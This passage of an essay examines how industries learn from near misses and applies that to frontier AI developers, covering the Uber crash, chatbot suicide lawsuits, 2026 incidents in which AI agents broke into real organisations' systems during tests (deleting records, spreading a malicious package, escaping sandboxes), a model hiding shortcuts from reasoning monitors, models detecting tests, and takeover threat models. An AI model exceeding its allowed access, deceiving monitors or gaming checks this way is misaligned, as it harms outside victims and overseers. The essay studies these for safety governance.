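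The critics then applied the standard method to real liver transplants and found strong signs of learning from patients' deaths. But the same method showed an effect about twice as large in random data made to resemble the transplants. They then used a better method, comparing each operation with the one before it at the same hospital, and found almost no sign of learning across more than 111,000 transplants. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's chance of dying within a day was 0.8 percentage points higher, against an average of about 1.1%.

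This result doesn't prove that surgeons learn nothing. Anaesthetists took years to turn Cooper's incident studies into new equipment and rules, and a change that slow would not show up in a comparison with the next few patients. A patient who dies within a day may also have been too ill to save, leaving little to learn.

The criticism is most serious for the rocket study, which used running totals of successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan avoided part of the problem by using a three-year window, and their main result concerns the variety of causes, not the number of accidents. Madsen's 85% may be too high for a related reason. Fatal accidents are so rare that many mines have only one on record, and every later year at such a mine is bound to look safe. The criticism is weaker for the 2016 airline study, because such a flaw should have produced apparent learning from both obvious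 and hidden dangers, and the researchers found it only for the obvious ones.

### When near misses teach

People are most likely to learn from non-fatal events when they can see how close the harm came and someone has to act on the findings. Judging such events by how they ended, as NASA did with the O-rings, is most likely to leave people reassured. An organisation can influence which happens.

Outside analysis can help companies learn from accidents. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) found that American freight railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own between 1975 and 2001. Most of that learning came through outside investigators' recommendations and through regulation. Railroads seldom worked out the lessons by studying each other, which suggests that publishing an accident report is not enough for other companies to learn from it.

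Outside recommendations also need someone to enforce them. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) report that the Federal Railroad Administration had 102 open recommendations from safety investigators, some dating back to 1998. It was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of them, and had no immediate plans for the rest. Some of the measures had been raised repeatedly after earlier accidents.

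Railroads have also made little use of near misses. NASA runs a confidential scheme for reporting them, modelled on the one for pilots that James Reason admired, but Kelley (2025) found that railroads had rejected it. American trains have derailed more than 1,000 times a year over the past decade, so the companies have many incidents to learn from.

Learning also depends on what investigators look for. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of American gas pipeline operators from 2002 to 2012, found that failures with causes other than human error attracted less attention and led to weaker learning. Managers can't fix a corroded pipe by retraining someone, but it may be a better warning than a human error.

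Leaders can also change what their staff count as a near miss. Madsen and colleagues found that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. A rise in reported near misses may therefore mean that an organisation has become more alert, even though it looks like bad news.

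## AI developers, 2018 to December 2026: what has failed and how companies have responded

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have had thousands of near misses and only a few deaths to learn from. Most of their failures have been recoverable, but people have died in a crash involving self-driving software and after long conversations with chatbots. Some lesser damage, such as a leak of private pictures, is also permanent.

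### Uber's self-driving car, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, much as AECL had left the interlocks out of the Therac-25.

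The NTSB, whose investigators had the car's data, found that the probable cause was the employee's inattention. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of test drivers, and called these failings "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

Uber stopped road tests for nine months and promised to build a safety management system within five years. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, notes that its partner Volvo expected to be selling self-driving cars in large numbers in about the same time. He adds that Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations investigators made after a fatal 2016 crash involving its Autopilot system.

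The companies that later built chatbots had little reason to see these deaths as their own problem, because they sold a different product under different regulators. The main safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote from 2023 onwards concentrated on catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But two of Uber's problems recurred in 2026: the software met a situation that nobody had tested, and the person supervising it had stopped paying attention because it usually worked.

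### Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the chatbots and that the company had failed to protect him. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died in April aged 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families, including those of adults, sued later that year.

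These are allegations. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

Chatbot makers have trouble establishing whether their product caused a death, as anaesthetists did for a century, because each death has another possible explanation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some would have died whatever a chatbot told them, and a chatbot may have helped others to stay alive. To measure chatbots' overall effect, researchers would have to compare death rates among similar people who did and did not use them, which is much harder than reading transcripts.

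OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November, about 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death. California passed a law in October 2025 requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

This sequence fits the saying that rules are written in blood fairly well. Parental controls were already a familiar idea, and Garcia's lawsuit had publicised the hazard six months before Adam Raine died. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to refer people to crisis lines, but it added parental controls only after a family sued OpenAI itself. The companies treated the deaths as the result of faults in particular products. The harm to the families was irreversible, but the developers could correct the products and carry on.

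### Break-ins during tests, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes hundreds of agents coordinating their work on a message board. The agents were trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident the company had seen.

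According to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August. In all four, Claude was doing an exercise that involved breaking into a practice machine to find hidden information. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

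- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
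- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

These events were near misses for something larger, but they also did some harm. Copied data is harder to get back than deleted records, which may be recoverable from a backup.

Other developers had similar accidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test the institute ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in that case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first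 known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

By late September, Mills reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, so it is not a count of accidents. OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies, but Mills's sources expected the total to grow.

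### How Anthropic changed its explanation

At first Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in its models. TechSpot quotes its phrase "failure of operational security". If Claude really had mistaken the internet for a simulation, only the network needed fixing.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now thought the models had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in working on the task even when this could do harm. It said it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

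Its researchers reached the new view partly by rerunning the incidents. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it behaved differently. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own in the original incident, but that was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

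AI developers can rerun a near miss under the same conditions, which no other field in this history could do. A skier who safely crosses a dangerous slope can't cross it a hundred more times in the same snow to see how often it slides. Dillon and Tinsley found that people tend to judge a lucky escape as a success. A rerun is an unusually direct remedy because it shows how often the same situation would have ended badly.

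The researchers also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The drop is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that the newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is unclear whether they would be more careful with a real target.

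### Whether developers look for hazards in advance

Of the four signs of maturity, the search for hazards is the easiest to find among AI developers. The break-ins happened because the companies were already testing what their models could do in a cyberattack. Anthropic also publishes, with each new model, a system card, which is a long document of test results, including bad ones. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company disclosed that the model tried to escape from a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment where escaping was the only way to finish the task. Few chemical companies in the 1960s published anything comparable before starting up a plant.

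But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real, but it has since added one.

Part of the explanation is that the harmful behaviour was rare. The first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By the rule of three, testers would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that rare even once. But one outside partner had built all the exercises that went wrong, so the rate was higher than average on that partner's exercises, and a few hundred runs of the right exercise would have been more useful than 70,000 ordinary ones.

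Isolating the network would have been a simpler precaution, and it would have prevented all four incidents. The instructions told Claude that the network was closed, but nobody made sure that it was. A HAZOP team reviewing the test design would probably have asked what would happen if the network had a connection that the drawing didn't show. McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, had argued after the Hugging Face break-in that it was mainly a containment problem and that decades-old security practice still applied. Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented its incidents, though it also wants its models to behave properly when isolation fails.

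### Whether they report and study near misses

Developers' handling of near misses improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic told the affected organisations about the Mythos 5 incident and released the full record for others to study. It then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious.

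In October 2026 Google reported a subtler mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Developers ask models to write out their reasoning, partly so that people or other software can check it for signs of trouble. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

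Anyone tracking only the shortcuts the model took openly would have thought it was getting much better. BP's managers similarly misread the falling injury rate at Texas City. Google's account is close to an ideal near-miss report because it can help rivals avoid repeating the mistake.

Anthropic did not notice any of the four Claude break-ins as they happened. One took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Its first search began only after OpenAI had announced an accident, and that search missed some of the relevant records. Anthropic has since built monitors that can block such behaviour immediately, and these caught the incidents reliably in tests. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, still missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's persuasive claim to be in a simulation.

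The incidents also bear an uncomfortable resemblance to NASA's experience with O-rings. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models. One had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business exercise, and another had searched for users' passwords and other credentials. Anthropic studied these cases, described them in system cards and released the models. It was more open than most industries are, but NASA had also studied its damaged O-rings. Anthropic says the incidents have changed its view of how severe the consequences can be, a change NASA did not make until it had lost a crew.

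### What the law requires them to report

California and the European Union both require the largest developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has required reporting since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
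|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Harm that counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered models, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
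| Events that count without such harm | A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so clearly raises the risk of catastrophe | None in the Act itself |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |

Both laws therefore leave out most near misses. California's clause on deception is a sensible exception, but it would probably not have covered the Claude break-ins, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Europe's rules may cover more in practice. A code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which arguably include breaking into a company and deleting its records. But the code calls for data on near misses only as background to a serious incident.

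The reports published in 2026 were therefore mostly voluntary. A company that had kept quiet about a harmless escape might well have broken no law in California. American pilots have a stronger incentive to report, because doing so promptly protects them from most penalties. California's law does protect employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

### Whether people can stop work

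In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had done badly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). The company said the problem was safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had also paused training of its most capable models that month, and said it would resume only with better safeguards.

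This is the industry's clearest example of the third sign. OpenAI stopped because of a test result rather than an injury, even though it had a nearly finished product, a release date and strong competitors. Stopping set OpenAI back less than it might have, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,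 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into better ones.

Forecasters have tried to estimate what these measures achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers continue to observe them.

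| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later | 126 days |

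The six-week delay has so little effect because staff can keep improving their research methods with the models they already have. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than two or three days, and all these figures depend on a single model of a process that nobody has observed.

They also measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, and if that work makes the next model harder to steal or better behaved, the delay could be worth much more than three days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay serves that purpose. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for other stages of training. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.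 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a mixed verdict on the company's wider claim to have given up revenue for its mission, writing that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

In all of these cases the company's leaders decided to stop. It is less clear what happens when other employees want to stop. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow all the companies. That so many signed their names suggests they did not expect to lose their jobs for it, and that they doubted their employers would stop without outside help.

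For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. By November, many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some thought training should stop altogether. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that those executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and pointed to its delay.

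Anonymous sources are a poor guide to how many people share a view, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the report describes people who, like the man who ran du Pont's glazing mill in 1818, have noticed a danger and are not sure anyone will act on it. A better test of the third sign would be a case in which a junior researcher halted a valuable training run and the company backed the decision. Neither company has publicised such a case.

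### Whether rules hold under pressure and outsiders check them

Developers wrote most of their own safety rules and can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its main safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate protections ready. Both companies argued, in effect, that stopping alone would achieve little. That may be true, but a rule with an exception for competition will be weakest when companies are competing hardest. Anthropic's six-week delay later that year was a new decision that its leaders could have made differently.

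Outside checks have become more serious. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates frontier models. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. For its investigation of the break-ins, METR has access to a wide range of records and to employees, who may tell it confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

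METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research so much that people could not keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

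The public and private versions of the report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said the pace of research had not yet doubled. In the version METR read, the company's central estimate was just below a doubling, and it considered more than a doubling plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, because the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left readers more reassured than its writers were. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

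Readers can't judge the dispute for themselves because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern if speed is the danger, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. Even so, the public has to trust METR much as residents near a nuclear plant have to trust INPO, although INPO has the support of insurers and of a regulator that can close plants.

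METR has no authority to shut anything down. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson gave the company credit but found it worrying that a private business had made the decision. Amodei seems to agree at least in part. He had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. In the November essay, he asked for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Until it can, the fourth sign depends largely on each company's consent.

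## The argument over whether these lessons transfer to AI, 2022 to 2026

Most people in this argument think AI developers can learn something from nuclear plants and airlines. They disagree about how much of what those fields learned would still work on machines that nobody fully understands, in an industry that changes within months.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison say that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that people agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the atomic bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

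### The case for borrowing

David Manheim, who has written about safety culture for AI, thinks that other precautions depend on culture to work. Companies that do not care about safety turn audits and standards into box-ticking or cheat on them, as some car makers did on emissions tests. But he expects a safety culture for AI to be hard to build. Older safety cultures rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit hazards that workers face every day, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on people outside the company.

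*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, considers which habits of high-reliability organisations AI companies could copy. Tracking small failures looks easy to copy, but letting the person who knows most take charge looks harder, because the best designer of AI models may not be the person who thinks most carefully about danger.

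The main reason for doubt in the post is that air traffic controllers do roughly the same job every day and get quick feedback on their mistakes, while AI researchers are trying to make something new. The engineers who design new aircraft may therefore be a better model than the crews who operate them, but the post includes no study of how those engineers work.

### A plan for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan, in which independent experts would check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its products, since a model can do harm before its release. The break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests, later illustrated this.

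The plan has four levels of assurance. At the first, which was the best that anyone had achieved by the end of 2025, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Developers keep changing their systems, so an audit's conclusions could be out of date within days. The plan therefore combines periodic audits with continuous monitoring.

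Many industries accepted outside oversight only after a disaster. American drug makers could sell new medicines without approval until after one called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926, believing that aeroplanes would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. The audit plan explicitly aims to improve safety "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst".

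Financial auditors did not prevent the collapse of Enron or Wirecard, and an auditor who depends on a few large clients has a reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want a separate body to supervise them. They also accept that audits cannot replace regulation. An auditor can report that an AI developer's claims are false, but somebody else has to make the developer stop, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down.

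### Completing every process and still failing

An audit would also be of limited use if the procedures it checks do not prevent accidents. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies could complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. They compare Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and identify four causes of drift:

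- pressure to produce, which makes people prove that something is dangerous before they can stop it;
- past success, which people mistake for evidence of safety;
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from those who could act on them;
- regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

If a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after its release, the developer may trust both the model and the tests more than it should, and require less evidence for the next model. NASA's reviews of the O-rings became more lenient in much the same way.

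Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that all three of the historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often drift has that result. They also admit that the evidence from AI companies would look similar if the companies were learning under difficult conditions rather than drifting. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at what prompts a company to change its safety policies. A company that is learning should revise them when it discovers something about safety, while a drifting company should loosen them when a rival gets ahead.

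By that test, the record is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 exception for competition and Anthropic's abandoned promise of 2026 look like drift, but Anthropic seems to have learned from its break-ins, since it built monitors afterward.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. A good culture lets a junior engineer challenge a senior one, but engineers still have to find the hazard and, ideally, redesign the system to remove it.

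They give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that correctly showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

According to Kroll and colleagues, managers are more likely to act on a warning if they have agreed beforehand that it will determine their decision. They cite the error budgets of online services as a success. Leaders can usually override the budget, though site reliability engineers deliberately make that difficult. But internet companies already profit from reliability. Where safety would only cost a company money, Kroll and colleagues expect outside pressure to be necessary.

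AI developers have already borrowed one tool, the safety case, but may have left out much of what made it useful. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI mostly concern whether to release a finished model. These cases rest largely on tests that found no serious problem.

Aerospace engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until the product goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests supply only part of the evidence. Without that history, Feakins and colleagues warn, developers may produce "paper safety", a document that approves a decision they have already made. Hudson saw a similar problem in European industry, where companies wrote safety cases and then didn't use them.

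### Machines without a specification

AI developers may be unable to copy the aerospace approach in full. Engineers design an engine part by part, but AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who worked at an engineering research firm before moving to AI safety, develops this objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

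Byrnes's former colleagues built parts for missiles and spacecraft. They knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict its test measurements. A bridge designer similarly knows how far a bridge is allowed to sway under a given load. But suppose a company wants an AI that can found and run a business as successful as Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how such an AI should run a cloud computing business, because nobody had invented that kind of business yet.

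Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes clever people had ever made. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages describing how AI should behave in different uses and how much error to tolerate. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that developers already write long specifications like this for chatbots, which makes it harder to persuade people that the method will stop working.

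A better reply is that engineers can specify what must not happen. Kroll and colleagues recommend a method called STAMP from Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25. Applied to the cybersecurity exercises of 2026, it might go like this:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as damage to a stranger's computer.
2. Identify the conditions that could lead to each loss. Here, a model with instructions to attack has a route to the internet.
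3. Work out who or what controls that condition. A network setting is supposed to block the route.
4. Check how anyone would know that the control had failed. In this case nobody was checking.

None of these steps requires a description of everything the model should do. Byrnes answers that prohibitions are no easier to guarantee. A capable system could find loopholes in a long list of forbidden acts, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the spirit of even a short one. This is a strong objection to relying on the model's own restraint, but a weaker one to physical barriers, which do not depend on the model's goals. But barriers become less dependable as models get better at finding gaps in them, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test environment by combining several security flaws.

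### Whether small failures resemble large ones

Even a developer that studied every small failure might prepare for the wrong accident. Byrnes compares current tests to driving a car slowly round a dry indoor track. A car that succeeds there 99.99% of the time might still crash at high speed in cold rain. Increasing the speed gradually does not necessarily help. If a large enough nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, exploding one a tenth as powerful would give no warning.

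The history is more encouraging than that, because the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the foam strike on Atlantis and the Therac-20's blown fuses all closely resembled the disasters that followed. But investigators noticed these resemblances after the disasters, when they knew where to look. Nobody knows how many disasters had no recognisable precursor.

AI is also hard to test because a model, unlike a valve, may detect that it is being tested, as newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulated exercise, and behave differently as a result. The most worrying case would be a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere.

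A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes a related problem in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. Drivers notice a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. Engineers call the first an evident failure and the second a hidden one. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Google's accidental penalty in 2026 had a similar effect on shortcuts.

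One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested borrowing redundancy by having many AI systems check one another. If three independent checkers each missed 1% of dangerous actions, all three would miss only one in a million. But three copies of the same model might share a blind spot and together miss nearly 1%. Butler and Finelli had the same worry about separately written versions of a program.

### When there is no second attempt

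Every field in this history had another chance after its worst accident. Du Pont rebuilt his mills after the 1818 accident, and NASA flew again after Challenger. This is partly a selection effect, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. The record therefore cannot show that people always get to try again.

Byrnes thinks the critical moment will come when AI systems are spreading on their own and could take power permanently. If they act badly then, nobody will be able to withdraw them and release a corrected version. Barkett and colleagues add that investigators might not be able to work out why a large AI failure happened, so people might learn little even if they survive a lesser disaster.

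Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt. Byrnes's colleagues could not test their sensor for the Parker Solar Probe in the sun's outer atmosphere, yet it worked there. They had tested it against heat and radiation separately, and they understood the physics well enough to predict its behavior. Byrnes uses this success to show how much understanding AI developers would need, and he thinks they are nowhere near it.

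The engineer writing for MIRI compares AI with risks that other people have knowingly accepted:

| Event | Risk |
|---|---|
| One death from a single hazard at a well-run refinery | About 1 in 10,000 a year at most |
| Death of a NASA crew | At most 1 in 270 per mission |
| A nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere | The physicist Arthur Compton would have left the Manhattan Project if it exceeded 3 in a million |
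| Human extinction caused by AI | 5% to 10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts |

The lower survey figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. But Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from known physics, while the AI experts were giving opinions about an event that has never happened. Their estimate also covers a whole field over many years, rather than one project. Even divided by 1,000, it would still be about 17 times Compton's limit.

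The engineer says that mature industries do not begin operations unless they can assure the necessary level of safety. This is a good standard, but they have not always met it. NASA launched the shuttle even though its managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 1,000.

Kroll and colleagues reject the whole discussion of extinction by future systems because they think it distracts from harm AI is already doing. For example, one health-care program estimated how ill patients were from how much had been spent on their care. Because less money went to Black patients with the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs, although its developers had been looking out for bias.

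If AI can cause only harms like these, developers could improve by learning from them, as anaesthetists did, though many people might suffer first. Even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe would make that way of learning unacceptable.

### Competition and the cost of care

A developer that spends months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Customers cannot easily tell the two apart, because the careless company can make the same promises more cheaply. Brundage and colleagues think audits would help show customers the difference. Governments could refuse to buy unaudited systems, and insurers could charge less to businesses that used audited ones. The nuclear industry's insurer already charges less to plants with high INPO grades. Kroll and colleagues add that leading AI experts can choose their employers, and some leave companies they think are not serious about safety.

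These incentives work best when the customer is the person at risk. Someone choosing a chatbot to write software has little reason to pay more to protect strangers from a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues also concede that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the costs while the others still put the public at risk.

Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety may speed up a race and raise total risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Climbers seem to have responded similarly to better ropes and belays by attempting harder routes. Competition is therefore a fairly strong objection to voluntary measures, but a much weaker one to rules that bind every developer.

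### Eight years and 27 doublings

Anaesthetists took eight years to get from Cooper's first incident study, in 1978, to a national monitoring standard. METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 27 times in eight years.

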